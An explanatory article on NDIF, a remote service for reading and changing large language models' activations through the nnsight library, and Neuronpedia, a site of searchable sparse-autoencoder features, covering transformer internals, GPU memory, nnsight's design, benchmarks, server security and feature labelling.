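# NDIF and Neuronpedia: shared public infrastructure for interpretability research

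## What are NDIF and Neuronpedia, and why were they built?

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a research computing service that lets scientists read and change what happens inside large language models while the models run. A language model is a neural network that predicts text, and "inference" means running one after it has been trained. A team at Northeastern University in Boston develops NDIF with a grant from the US National Science Foundation (NSF). It runs on graphics processors (GPUs) in Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. A researcher writes an experiment on a laptop with nnsight, an open-source Python library from the same team, and sends it to a copy of the model on those GPUs. The models include Llama-3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), and the much smaller gpt-oss-20B, according to NDIF's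 *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*. NDIF is free, and its computers are available to educational and research users with a US affiliation or collaborator, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. Anyone can run nnsight on their own hardware.

Neuronpedia is a free, open-source website for looking up what the parts of a language model respond to. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started it in 2023. Most of its content concerns features, which are directions in a model's internal numbers that often match something a person can describe, such as cats. Visitors can search 50 million of these and similar items, and open a feature's page to see the passages of text that activate it most strongly. They can also strengthen a feature in a live model to see how the replies change, or draw a graph of the steps a model took to reach a given word. Other programs can use the same functions through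 an application programming interface (API).

Both services are tools for interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings.

### What happens in a forward pass

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it scores every token in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next. This computation is called a forward pass. To generate a paragraph, the model runs a new forward pass for each token it adds.

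Most current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes them in a way that much later interpretability work builds on. A transformer first looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. That vector then passes through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96), and each layer adds another vector to it. Elhage and colleagues use the term "residual stream" for the running total of the token's original vector and everything the layers have added so far. It can be hundreds of numbers long in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

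Each layer makes two additions. Attention comes first, and it moves information between tokens. A layer has several attention heads working in parallel, and for token $i$ each head computes

$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream of token $j$, $W_V$ and $W_O$ are matrices that training has fixed, and $A_{ij}$ sets how much token $i$ takes from token $j$. The head works out the $A_{ij}$ afresh for every input by comparing the tokens' vectors. In "The capital of France is", the model has to produce its answer at the word "is", and attention is the only way for anything about France to get there.

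The second addition comes from the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which treats each token separately. It projects the vector into a wider space, often four times as wide, applies a nonlinear function there, and projects the result back. The entries in the wider space are the MLP's neurons. Leaving out a rescaling step, a whole layer is

$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i + \sum_h h(x)_i, \qquad x_i^{\text{new}} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

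After the last layer the model multiplies the final token's residual stream by one more matrix, the unembedding, and gets its scores.

An activation is a vector of numbers that the network computes at one point while processing an input. Examples include the residual stream of one token after layer 20, the output of one attention head, and the row of neuron values inside one MLP. Activations depend on the input text, unlike the weights, which stay the same for every input. Neuronpedia's current software can read or overwrite activations at 34 standard points in a model (Lin, 2026, *Introducing*).

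### Why researchers read and change activations

Researchers can answer some questions just by reading a model's internal values. Because the residual stream is a running sum, they can apply the unembedding matrix to it after any layer, as if the model stopped there, and see which next token scores highest. Interpretability researchers call this the logit lens. *Formulation* (Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii, 2024), a set of course notes from the laboratory of NDIF's director David Bau, derives it from a line of algebra. Multiplying a sum by a matrix is the same as multiplying each term and then adding, so every attention head and every MLP makes a separable contribution to the final scores.

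Reading activations can show that a pattern tracks some property of the text, such as whether a statement is true, but not whether the later layers use that pattern. To find out, the researcher deliberately changes the activation during the run, which is called an intervention, and checks whether the output changes.

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the library and the service, describes a small experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. The researchers give the model the words "The truth is the" and, at the last token, set three neurons in layer 16 to 10. The model then produces the opposite meaning, for example "lie" instead of "truth". This is decent evidence that these three neurons, out of thousands, can affect the answer on this prompt, but it is little evidence of what they do elsewhere, and 10 may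 be well outside the range they reach on ordinary text.

Other experiments need gradients, which measure how much an output would change if an activation or weight changed slightly. Weights, activations and gradients make up the model internals.

*NDIF*, an abstract describing the service to neuroscientists, notes that nobody can yet record and alter the activity of a full brain in fine detail. Anyone with a neural network's weights and a large enough computer can do both to the network, but that doesn't mean they understand the numbers they see. Thomas Fel, who studied vision models at Harvard's Kempner Institute, told the Harvard Gazette in *'A beautiful puzzle'* (2026) that he thinks of a model as a glass box: "We can see it, we just don't know what it means yet."

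Part of the difficulty is that many neurons send their results through one vector, the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues note that halfway through a 50-layer model, the 25 earlier layers contain 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. They expect such activations to be unusually hard to interpret. The features on Neuronpedia come largely from attempts to separate this vector into parts that can be named.

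### Closed models and open weights

Commercial chat services don't allow any of this. The company runs the model on its own machines, keeps the weights secret, and sends back text. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues note that commercial APIs withhold the intermediate activations and gradients, and NDIF counts ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini among these services. If a user asks a chatbot how it arrived at an answer, the reply is more output from the same hidden process, and the user has no activations to check it against.

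Anyone the licence permits can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Researchers can then run the whole forward pass on a machine they control, and insert code between two layers to copy or replace an activation. Some of these models are very large. For example, NVIDIA lists Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion parameters, as downloadable.

Open weights do not help much if researchers can only reach the model through a chat interface. For example, Argonne National Laboratory runs a service with open models from Google, Meta and OpenAI. It is open to people with credentials from the laboratory or its computing facility (ALCF), and on request to users from other US Department of Energy laboratories. ALCF's *AI Inference* describes access through web pages and "OpenAI-compatible APIs", the format of a commercial text service. This suits a scientist who wants answers from a model,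 but one who wants to overwrite three neurons in layer 16 needs a different interface or a private copy of the model.

### How much memory a private copy takes

A GPU works quickly only on numbers that sit in its own memory, so the weights should fit there before the first forward pass. The rule is simple:

$$\text{memory for the weights} = \text{number of parameters} \times \text{bytes per parameter}$$

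These models are often run in 16-bit precision, which takes 2 bytes per parameter. High-end research GPUs such as NVIDIA's A100 and H100 commonly have 80 GB of memory, which gives the following minimum GPU counts.

| Parameters | Weights at 16 bits | 80 GB GPUs, at least | Weights at 8 bits | 80 GB GPUs, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 1 | 8 GB | 1 |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 2 | 70 GB | 1 |
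| 405 billion | 810 GB | 11 | 405 GB | 6 |
| 1 trillion | 2 TB | 25 | 1 TB | 13 |

The model in the 405-billion row needs an eleventh GPU because its weights take up 810 GB and ten GPUs hold only 800 GB. University clusters have the same problem at the level of nodes, the individual computers that make up a cluster. Each node of DeltaAI, a companion machine to Delta, has four 96 GB GPUs, or 384 GB in total, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Hardware and Network*. Llama-3.1-405B at 16 bits therefore has to spread over three nodes. AIwire (2024) reported plans for additional nodes with more than a terabyte of GPU memory each, partly for research on language models. One of those nodes would hold all 810 GB.

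Storing weights in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the memory they need. The National Research Platform, a computing network for academics, serves a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model this way, according to its documentation, so the weights take about 235 GB instead of 470. Because the weights are rounded, an 8-bit copy computes slightly different activations from the 16-bit original, and a researcher who works on it is, strictly speaking, studying a slightly different network. The largest models are still hard to fit even at 8 bits. Llama-3.1-405B exceeds the memory of a DeltaAI node by 21 GB.

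Mixture-of-experts models, such as Kimi K2.6, use only some of their weights for each token. This reduces computation, but all the weights normally stay in memory because the next token may use any of them.

The figures in the table are minimums because they count only the memory needed for the weights. A running model also stores intermediate results for the tokens it has already processed, which take up more memory as the text gets longer and the number of simultaneous requests grows. Lin's software includes a calculator that adds up these memory requirements before a user rents a GPU. Experiments with gradients need still more memory, since the activations from the forward pass generally have to be kept until the gradient calculation uses them.

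Studying large models also takes engineering work. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues put the practical limit for a laboratory with 80 GB GPUs at about 70 billion parameters. Beyond that, researchers have to split the weights over several machines and make the experiment's code work with the split, which is unrelated to their scientific question. Goodfire, an interpretability company, published a post in February 2026 on collecting activations from a trillion-parameter model, but work at that scale is not feasible for a doctoral student with one or two GPUs.

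### Two different needs

NDIF was built to address the hosting problem. According to NDIF, it is impractical for individual institutions to provide the computing that such experiments require. NSF, announcing its $9 million award, called this kind of access to leading models "currently unavailable in academia". The nnsight developers had made a similar argument to the makers of PyTorch, the software nnsight is built on. In a forum post, *NNsight and pytorch and large model remote inference*, they predicted that renting machines to run open models of around 500 billion parameters would be too expensive and complex.

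Time on an ordinary supercomputer only partly solves the problem. A supercomputing centre typically gives each group whole machines for a period, and each group then loads its own copy of the model's weights, even for an experiment that takes a fraction of a second. NDIF uses co-tenancy, which means many users can run different experiments on one loaded copy. Twenty groups studying Llama-3.1-405B can then share one set of GPUs instead of needing twenty sets.

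A group with plenty of GPUs may still want to use Neuronpedia. To learn what a feature responds to, researchers have to run a large body of text through the model, record where the feature is active, select the passages that activate it most strongly, write a description and build a page to display the results. They then have to repeat this for millions of other features. Neuronpedia stores the results and provides the pages, so each group doesn't have to build its own. When Lin released the code, the public data exceeded 4 TB and included over 50 million explanations and 3 billion activations from 11 models (Lin, 2025, *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*). The site now lists about forty models. Most have 32 billion parameters or fewer, with the clear exceptions of Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion, so the collection is not meant specifically for very large models.

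The first Neuronpedia was a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, an old and tiny model. It grew into a game with pixel art and leaderboards in which players wrote explanations of neurons. They submitted more than 10,000, and half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. But the game was useful for only one narrow research question, and in early 2024 Lin closed it and turned to building tools for interpretability researchers in general. Lin says his motive is safety, because people have a better chance of aligning AI models with human interests if they understand the models before they become very powerful. NDIF's stated aims also include safety, though it puts more weight on open and reproducible science.

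The roles of NDIF and Neuronpedia overlap somewhat. NDIF has a browser application, Workbench, for people who do not want to write code. Neuronpedia runs live models for steering, which means adding a multiple of a chosen direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour.

NDIF and Neuronpedia are separate organisations. Neuronpedia belongs with Decode Research, which also maintains SAELens, a library for training the networks that find features. The two teams have worked together, however. *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026), a January post with authors from both teams, announced that Neuronpedia was using nnsight to run several models, including gpt-oss, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 70B. That technical link was short-lived, as by the end of August Lin had released interp-engine, which he built to run all of Neuronpedia's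 production work.

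## How does an experiment run on NDIF?

The three-neuron experiment on Llama-3.1-8B is convenient to follow through NDIF, because Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues print the whole nnsight program and it is only twelve lines long:

```python
from nnsight import LanguageModel
model_id = "meta-llama/Meta-Llama-3.1-8B"
lm = LanguageModel(model_id)
mlp = lm.model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj
neurons = [394, 5490, 8929]
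prompt = "The truth is the"
with lm.trace(prompt, remote=True):
    mlp.input[:, -1, neurons] = 10
    out = lm.output.save()
last = out["logits"][:, -1].argmax()
prediction = lm.tokenizer.decode(last)
print(prediction)
```

The first three lines name the model and build a stand-in for it on the researcher's computer. The stand-in has every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, with the right names and shapes, but no weights, so it takes up very little memory.

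The fourth line specifies where to intervene. The `down_proj` matrix projects the MLP's wide vector back to the size of the residual stream, so its input is the row of neuron values. The fifth line lists the three neurons by number.

The indented block after `with` is the experiment. Its first line sets the three neurons to 10 at the last token (`-1`) of every prompt in the batch (`:`). Its second line requests the model's output. The remaining lines are ordinary Python that finds the highest-scoring token and prints it.

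`remote=True` is the only part of the code specific to NDIF. Without it, nnsight loads the weights on the researcher's own machine and runs the block there. NDIF suggests developing a method locally on a small model, then running the same code remotely on a large one. Users must sign up for a free API key to run code remotely, according to NDIF's *Get Started*.

The experiment can also be written in plain PyTorch. The researcher writes a function that changes the three neurons and attaches it to the module as a hook, so that PyTorch calls it whenever the model reaches that module. After running the model, the researcher removes the hook. This takes six lines instead of the three needed with nnsight. The bigger difference is that a hook has to run in the same program as the model, whereas nnsight lets the researcher write the experiment on one computer and run it on another.

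### The intervention graph

In the original design, nnsight recorded the block's operations to run later instead of executing them line by line. When Python reached `mlp.input`, there was no activation yet, so nnsight returned a placeholder. Each operation on a placeholder added a step to a list. By the end of the block, the list described the whole experiment. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call this description the intervention graph. A researcher could store it as a JSON text file, keep it under version control or send it to a server.

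The definition starts from the model's own computation graph, $C = (V, A, E)$. The nodes in $V$ are values, such as the output of layer 15. The nodes in $A$ are operations, which in nnsight correspond to PyTorch modules. The edges in $E$ connect values to the operations that use them, and operations to the values they produce. A researcher's edit is a second, much smaller graph $C' = (V', A', E')$ of the same kind, and two sets of edges join it to the model:

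$$\mathcal{G} \subseteq V \times A' \quad \text{(getters)}, \qquad \mathcal{S} \subseteq V' \times A \quad \text{(setters)}$$

A getter carries a value from the model into the researcher's edit, and a setter carries a value from the edit back into the model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call this joining of the two graphs interleaving. In the example, a getter takes the row of neuron values, an operation overwrites three of them with 10, and a setter passes the changed row to `down_proj`. The model then continues as if it had computed those values. Another getter takes the final output for the researcher.

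The combined graph must not contain a cycle. For example, a user cannot read the output of layer 20 and use it to change layer 5 in the same forward pass, because the output of layer 20 depends on layer 5. Formally, for a getter $(v_i, a'_j)$ and a setter $(v'_k, a_l)$, no path may lead from $a_l$ to $v_i$ or from $v'_k$ to $a'_j$.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues state this rule for every getter and every setter in the graph, which is stricter than they can mean. The three-neuron experiment writes to layer 16 and then reads the final output, and a path leads from layer 16 to that output. This is harmless because the value written, 10, doesn't depend on the final output. The rule works if it applies separately to each edit in which the value written back comes from the value read.

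To run the graph, nnsight splits it into pieces and uses PyTorch hooks to attach each piece to the module it depends on. When the forward pass reaches layer 16, the piece that changes the neurons runs, and then the forward pass continues. After the run, nnsight removes the hooks.

nnsight also discards intermediate values as soon as it can. For each step in the graph, it counts the later steps that still need the result, and it frees the memory when the count reaches zero. Calling `.save()` adds a step that does nothing except keep the count above zero, so the value is still in memory at the end. Only saved values return to the laptop for this reason.

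Saving less can greatly reduce the amount of data sent over the network. The example saves the model's entire output, which includes a score for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the prompt, but uses only one of those scores. If the researcher searched for the highest score inside the block and saved only the result, NDIF would send back a single number.

Mistakes are more annoying when the model runs on a remote machine. The original design could therefore test a block of code on "fake" tensors, which have a shape and a data type but no contents. This test catches errors, such as adding two vectors of different lengths, before the real model runs, but it can't show whether the experiment makes sense.

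### From the laptop to the GPUs and back

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also describe what happened after nnsight sent the graph. The path has six steps:

1. nnsight converts the graph to JSON and sends it to NDIF's front end, a web server.
2. The front end places the request in a queue. A router then passes it to the right model, using Ray, an open-source system for spreading work over many machines.
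3. If the model is split over several GPUs, one of them receives the request first and copies it to the others. All of them wait until they have the whole graph.
4. The model runs, with the researcher's operations interleaved.
5. The first GPU collects the saved values and puts them in an object store, which is a holding area for results.
6. A message tells the laptop that the job is complete. nnsight downloads the values, and `out` in the example then holds the model's output, including the scores.

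Llama-3.1-8B fits on one GPU, so the third step is trivial for it. The step is harder for Llama-3.1-405B, which NDIF splits across GPUs by tensor parallelism. Each GPU holds a slice of the large weight matrices and computes a slice of the result, so no single GPU has the complete row of neurons. If a request changes neuron 5490, that neuron could be on any of the GPUs.

When an experiment uses a value that is split across GPUs, the NDIF server records which GPU held which slice, gathers the slices into one full tensor, applies the researcher's operations, and splits the result the same way. The researcher can therefore refer to neuron 5490 without knowing how the value was split. Gathering the slices requires some communication between GPUs, but it removes the engineering work that otherwise makes models beyond 70 billion parameters awkward to study.

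To load a divided model, the server first builds the same kind of weightless stand-in that the laptop has. It then reads the weights in piece by piece, converting each module to its divided version as it goes, so that it never holds too much of the undivided model in memory at once.

Many experiments need thousands of forward passes, and sending each as a separate request would be slow. nnsight can group them into a session, which it sends as one request. In one of the paper's examples, the researcher trains a small add-on to the last MLP of Llama-3.1-70B so that the model answers "Paris" to a blank prompt. The server creates the add-on's parameters, runs the training loop over 100 examples in batches of 10, and sends back the trained parameters. The activations and gradients stay on the server. A session also gets around the rule against cycles, since a later forward pass can use a value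 from an earlier one.

### Sharing one copy of the model

The main reason for this design was co-tenancy, which means that researchers take turns using a model that stays loaded. That way, nobody ties up GPUs while thinking about what to try next.

When Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues wrote the paper, NDIF ran one request at a time for each copy of a model. They tested the effect with up to 100 simulated users sharing one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on a 48 GB GPU. Over 30 seconds, the users all sent short prompts, and each asked for the output of a random layer. The median response time rose roughly in proportion to the number of users, and response times became less predictable. Sharing the model saved memory and loading time, but the forward passes still took as long as before, and users had to wait for one another.

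The plan for NDIF was to combine requests from several users into one batch, so that a single forward pass could serve all of them. GPUs usually process ten prompts much more efficiently together than one after another. Each experiment would have access only to its own rows of the batch. NDIF now describes its users as "sharing preloaded models simultaneously", but this could mean either combined batches or a fast queue.

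Petals, an earlier open-source system, instead splits a large model across volunteers' computers. Each volunteer hosts a few layers, and a prompt's activations pass from one machine to the next. Researchers run their own code on their own computers, which is good for security because nobody else has to run it. But each time they change an activation, they have to receive it over the network, edit it and send it back before the forward pass can continue.

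Garçon, an internal system that Anthropic described in 2021, is closer to NDIF. Anthropic's researchers can use it to inspect and alter large models on a remote cluster by attaching arbitrary code. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say this makes it unsafe for two users to share a loaded model, so each user needs a separate copy. That may be acceptable for a company with many GPUs, but it would defeat the purpose of a national service.

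Several features support the claim that NDIF is safe. Interleaving doesn't change the model's own computation graph, so the three neurons return to normal for the next user. Users work with a copy of the parameters and can't access the originals. They also need permission to use the model. To build the stand-in, nnsight has to download the model's configuration from Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish open weights, and some developers approve users there individually.

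These measures relied on the graph itself. nnsight supported 217 basic PyTorch operations, and a server can check each step of a graph against a list of permitted operations, which is much easier than working out in advance what an arbitrary Python program will do.

### How fast was it?

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed the system in the version of their paper for ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference. The software has changed a lot since then, so their figures describe how the system performed at the time.

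The paper's test was activation patching, a common intervention in which the researcher copies an activation from one run into another. For example, the paper gives Llama-3.1-8B the prompts "The Colosseum is located in the city of" and "The Louvre is located in the city of". Copying one activation after the word "Colosseum" into the same layer of the Louvre run changes the answer from "Paris" to "Rome". The timings are for 32 examples of indirect object identification, a task in which the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names.

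On a single machine with four H100 GPUs, nnsight was about as fast as the alternative libraries. Patching Llama-3.1-8B took 0.34 seconds with nnsight and between 0.33 and 0.35 seconds with TransformerLens, pyvene and baukit. Similar times are expected, since nearly all the time goes into the model's own arithmetic. TransformerLens took about 21 seconds to load the model, compared with 5 or 6 for the others, probably because it first converts the weights into a standard format.

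The comparison between local and remote runs is more useful. The table gives times in seconds for several models, with NDIF running on the same kind of hardware. The OPT models are an older family from Meta. Each total is the sum of the two measured times.

| Model | Own copy: loading | Own copy: patching | Own copy: total | NDIF: set-up | NDIF: patching | NDIF: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
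| OPT, 350 million | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| OPT, 2.7 billion | 1.87 | 0.12 | 1.99 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| OPT, 13 billion | 5.97 | 0.43 | 6.40 | 0.37 | 0.77 | 1.14 |
| OPT, 66 billion | 23.70 | 1.89 | 25.59 | 0.42 | 2.74 | 3.16 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 43.62 | 1.99 | 45.61 | 0.70 | 2.37 | 3.06 |

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues conclude that remote execution is faster for models of about 3 billion parameters and up, though the totals in the table put the threshold a little above 350 million. Both thresholds depend on including the time to load the weights. The patching step alone was slower on NDIF for every model they tested, usually by a third to two thirds of a second, because the request and the results have to cross a network.

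Whether NDIF saves time depends on the length of the experiment. With Llama-3.1-70B, NDIF saves about 43 seconds at the start compared with running a private copy, then loses about 0.38 seconds on each batch of 32 examples. A researcher with a private copy would catch up after roughly 114 batches, or four and a half minutes of work. Sessions would delay that point, since many batches can share one request.

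The comparison also leaves out the time a researcher may spend waiting, whether for hours in a university cluster's queue or behind other users on NDIF. The figures don't cover the people NDIF was mainly built for, who have no machine that could load a 70-billion-parameter model.

The comparison with Petals used private copies of both systems on a server with one GPU, over a network that carried about 60 MB per second. The two took about the same time for inference without intervention, but NDIF was much faster for activation patching. Petals had to send activations to the researcher's computer and back, while NDIF made the change on the server and returned only a summary score. This supports the decision to move the experiment to the model, at least for experiments that return little data. A researcher who wants to download every activation for a large amount of text would lose most of the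 advantage.

### Captured Python code replaces the graph

Newer versions of nnsight no longer turn the experiment into a fixed graph. According to NDIF's *nnsight*, the package description for version 0.6.2, nnsight captures the source code of the `with` block when Python reaches it, then skips over the block. It then starts the model and runs the captured code alongside the model in a separate thread, a line of execution that can pause and resume.

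In the three-neuron experiment, the thread starts, reaches `mlp.input` and pauses. The model runs its forward pass up to layer 16, where a hook passes the real neuron values to the thread. The thread sets three of them to 10 and moves on to `lm.output`, where it pauses again until the model has finished. PyTorch hooks still connect the experiment to the model, and researchers write nearly the same code as before, still using `.save()` to mark the values to keep.

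The main gain is that researchers can use ordinary Python on real values. Suppose someone wants to change the last layer only if an activation in the first layer is below some threshold. When nnsight built a graph first, that activation did not exist yet, so a normal `if` statement had nothing to test. Now the value exists by the time the `if` statement runs. NDIF's *NNsight AI Agent Guide*, a manual for AI coding assistants, labels such conditions a pattern for version 0.5 and later, which puts the change before January 2026, when version 0.5.14 came out. Printing a value in the middle of an experiment also works normally, which helps a great deal with debugging.

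The drawback is that the order of the lines matters. If a thread requests layer 5 and then layer 2, nnsight stops with an error because the model has already passed layer 2. The old rule against cycles has in effect become a rule that an experiment can use a value only to change things that happen later in the run.

Version 0.8.4 of NDIF's *nnsight* keeps this approach. Its documentation describes the block as ordinary Python that runs interleaved with the forward pass, and the same block runs remotely with `remote=True`. So NDIF must now accept researchers' Python code in some form, instead of the list of tensor operations it used to accept.

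The latest versions can also use vLLM, an open-source engine that many companies use to serve language models quickly to many users. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues had listed vLLM among the systems that give users no access to a model's internals, but the new wrapper lets researchers read and change activations while vLLM generates text. NDIF's *NNsight v0.5.14 Release Notes* (2026) list better handling of vLLM inputs and a live status display for remote jobs.

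nnsight's early support for vLLM was slow, though. *vLLM-Lens*, a post presenting a competing tool, reports that the tool ran 10.6 times as fast as nnsight 0.6.3's vLLM mode on the same task. The developers ran the tests on the cluster they had tuned their tool for, and they warn that this may bias the results. They also report that a much faster version of nnsight, still in development, roughly matches their tool's speed on a single machine. They did not test remote execution, so the results don't directly measure NDIF's speed. The results do show that nnsight's speed relative to competing tools now depends on the underlying engine, which hardly mattered in the 2025 benchmarks.

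### What keeps users apart now?

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues objected to Garçon on the grounds that arbitrary code makes a shared model unsafe. nnsight now runs the researcher's code too, so the original safety argument for NDIF no longer applies as stated. A tensor operation can only produce another tensor, but unless something stops it, Python code can open files, start other programs or look through the memory of the program running it.

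nnsight itself still prevents accidental interference. Interventions apply to a single run. If a researcher wants a lasting change, nnsight's `edit` function makes a modified version of the model and leaves the original alone. When one researcher puts several prompts in a batch, the code for each prompt sees only its own rows, which is the mechanism that the paper proposed for different users. The threads also take turns, so two of them cannot write to the same activation at once.

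None of this would stop someone trying to break into the server. NDIF needs a sandbox for that, which would limit the files and Python modules the code can use and how long it can run. The time limit matters even if everyone is honest, because an endless loop would block the model for all other users. NDIF does not describe a sandbox in the package descriptions for versions 0.6.2 and 0.8.4. It may well have one, since opening a national service to arbitrary code without one would be reckless. But the published argument for safe sharing describes a design that nnsight no longer uses, and it would help if NDIF published an updated argument.

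A security breach would be less serious at NDIF than at Anthropic. Anyone with a licence can download the models NDIF hosts, so there is little point in stealing the weights. But an attacker could reach other researchers' prompts and unpublished results, and perhaps disrupt the service. A group that wants to study sensitive text, such as medical records, should therefore ask NDIF about isolation between users before sending any.

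### Which computers and which models?

NDIF runs on Delta, a machine at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at Illinois, using H200 and A40 GPUs, according to NDIF's website. The paper instead names DeltaAI, a newer machine at the same centre, as NDIF's primary computing infrastructure, but the website is more recent. The likeliest explanation for the difference is a change of plan or a move, since NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI* announced DeltaAI as the host before that machine had launched.

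NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box*, a recent version of its home page, lists one node with eight H200s and six nodes with four A40s each, a total of 32 GPUs for the whole country. An H200 has 141 GB of memory and an A40 has 48 GB, so the H200 node has about 1,130 GB and each A40 node has 192 GB.

These numbers largely explain which models NDIF can keep ready. The same page marks Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B as "hot", and Llama-3.1-405B and DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, as "warm". Presumably, a hot model is in GPU memory and can answer at once, while NDIF can load a warm one quickly on request. At 16 bits, Llama-3.1-70B fits on one of the small nodes, but Llama-3.1-405B takes 810 GB and needs the H200 node. DeepSeek-R1 also needs that node, because it takes about 670 GB in the 8-bit form in which DeepSeek released it. The node can hold only one of them at a time unless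 NDIF shrinks Llama-3.1-405B to 8 bits as well, which would still leave very little memory for experiments.

So for the largest models, the first person to request one has to wait for the weights to load, and only later requests benefit from a preloaded copy. In the paper's tests, loading took about 44 seconds for 70 billion parameters and grew roughly in proportion to size, which would mean about four minutes for Llama-3.1-405B on similar hardware. That is still short compared with the wait in a cluster queue. But if one group wants Llama-3.1-405B and another wants DeepSeek-R1 on the same afternoon, they compete for the same eight GPUs. Co-tenancy doesn't help them, because it only lets people share the same model.

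Loading on demand also gives researchers more models to choose from. NDIF offers to deploy models on request, including checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. Researchers can use them to find out when in training a behaviour appeared. NDIF's examples include gpt-oss-20B from OpenAI, the older GPT-J, and FLUX.1-Schnell, which generates images. NDIF can run such different models because nnsight can wrap any PyTorch network, whereas TransformerLens handles only transformer language models. A status page lists the models currently available. The models NDIF names on these pages all came out in 2025 or earlier.

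NDIF's *Get Started* page and the two package descriptions don't list a rate limit. A researcher planning a large experiment, say one with a million prompts, would have to ask first how much of the service a single user may take up.

Workbench, the browser application, also runs its experiments on NDIF's hosted models. NDIF publishes the server code under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, so a group with programmers and its own cluster can run the server itself. A university, for example, could set up a private NDIF for its researchers and choose which models to keep loaded.

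## How does Neuronpedia make a model's features searchable?

Lin built Neuronpedia's original reference for GPT-2 Small from data published by OpenAI and the researcher Neel Nanda. It covered single neurons, which are hard to explain because one neuron often responds to several unrelated subjects. After the game closed in early 2024, Joseph Bloom directed the site's move to features found by sparse autoencoders. The site added an API in March 2024. Lin released the code and data on 31 March 2025, so anyone can run a private copy of the site with their own model and features.

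### What a sparse autoencoder does

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The idea is that a language model represents many more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts have to overlap. But a given piece of text involves only a few concepts, so it may be possible to identify them.

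Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write the two halves of an SAE as

$$z = \sigma(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = zW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder, on the left, turns the activation $x$ into a much longer list $z$ with one number for each feature. The decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation of the activation, $\hat{x}$. Each row of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction. The function $\sigma$ sets small values to zero. In Gemma Scope, a large set of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models, $\sigma$ keeps a value only if it reaches that feature's learned threshold.

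Training adjusts the weights to make this loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_0$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second counts the features that are not zero and charges $\lambda$ for each.

In a toy example, the activation is $x = (3.1, 3.9)$ and the dictionary has three features with directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. The encoder uses the same directions, with no biases and a threshold of 4 for every feature. It computes 3.1, 3.9 and $0.6 \times 3.1 + 0.8 \times 3.9 = 4.98$. Only the third value passes the threshold, so $z = (0, 0, 4.98)$ and the reconstruction is $4.98 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (2.988, 3.984)$. The squared error is 0.0196. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss is $0.0196 + 0.1 = 0.1196$.

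The first two features together could have rebuilt the activation perfectly, but the loss would be $0 + 2 \times 0.1 = 0.2$, so training favours the single feature. With $\lambda = 0.01$, it would favour the pair, because the pair's loss would be 0.02 and the single feature's would be 0.0296. The choice of $\lambda$ therefore affects which features an SAE learns, and researchers set it by judgement.

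Real SAEs are far larger. One that Neuronpedia hosts for layer 12 of Gemma-2-9B has 16,384 features, of which about 130 are active on an average token. Training uses no descriptions, so when it ends, nobody knows what a given feature, such as feature 4671, responds to.

### From a text corpus to a label

To find out, Neuronpedia runs a body of text through the model and the SAE. For the layer-12 SAE, it used 24,576 passages of 128 tokens (about 3.1 million tokens in total) from the Pile, a public collection of web pages, books, code and other text. For a newer Gemma 3 SAE, Neuronpedia reports using 238,145 passages of 512 tokens (about 122 million in total) from chat datasets. A larger corpus matters for rare features, which might otherwise have only a few examples.

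Besides the passages that activate each feature most strongly, the site lists the output tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses most. This list can be computed without running the model on any text, by multiplying the feature's direction by the unembedding matrix, as in the logit lens. It leaves out any effect the feature has through later layers.

A language model then writes the label. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* page describes a method that imitates one of Anthropic's and gives the labelling model 24 tokens of text around each peak, the token at the peak, and the ten output tokens that the feature promotes most. A simpler method, on the *np_max-act* page, leaves out the output tokens and forces a short answer.

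Nobody could check tens of millions of these labels by hand, and some are plainly broken. For one Gemma-3-27B feature, Neuronpedia has stored the labelling model's working notes as the label, starting with a list of peak tokens ("Lookout", "locked", "time") and followed by a reminder to write between 3 and 20 words. Fluent labels that are wrong do more harm because they are harder to spot.

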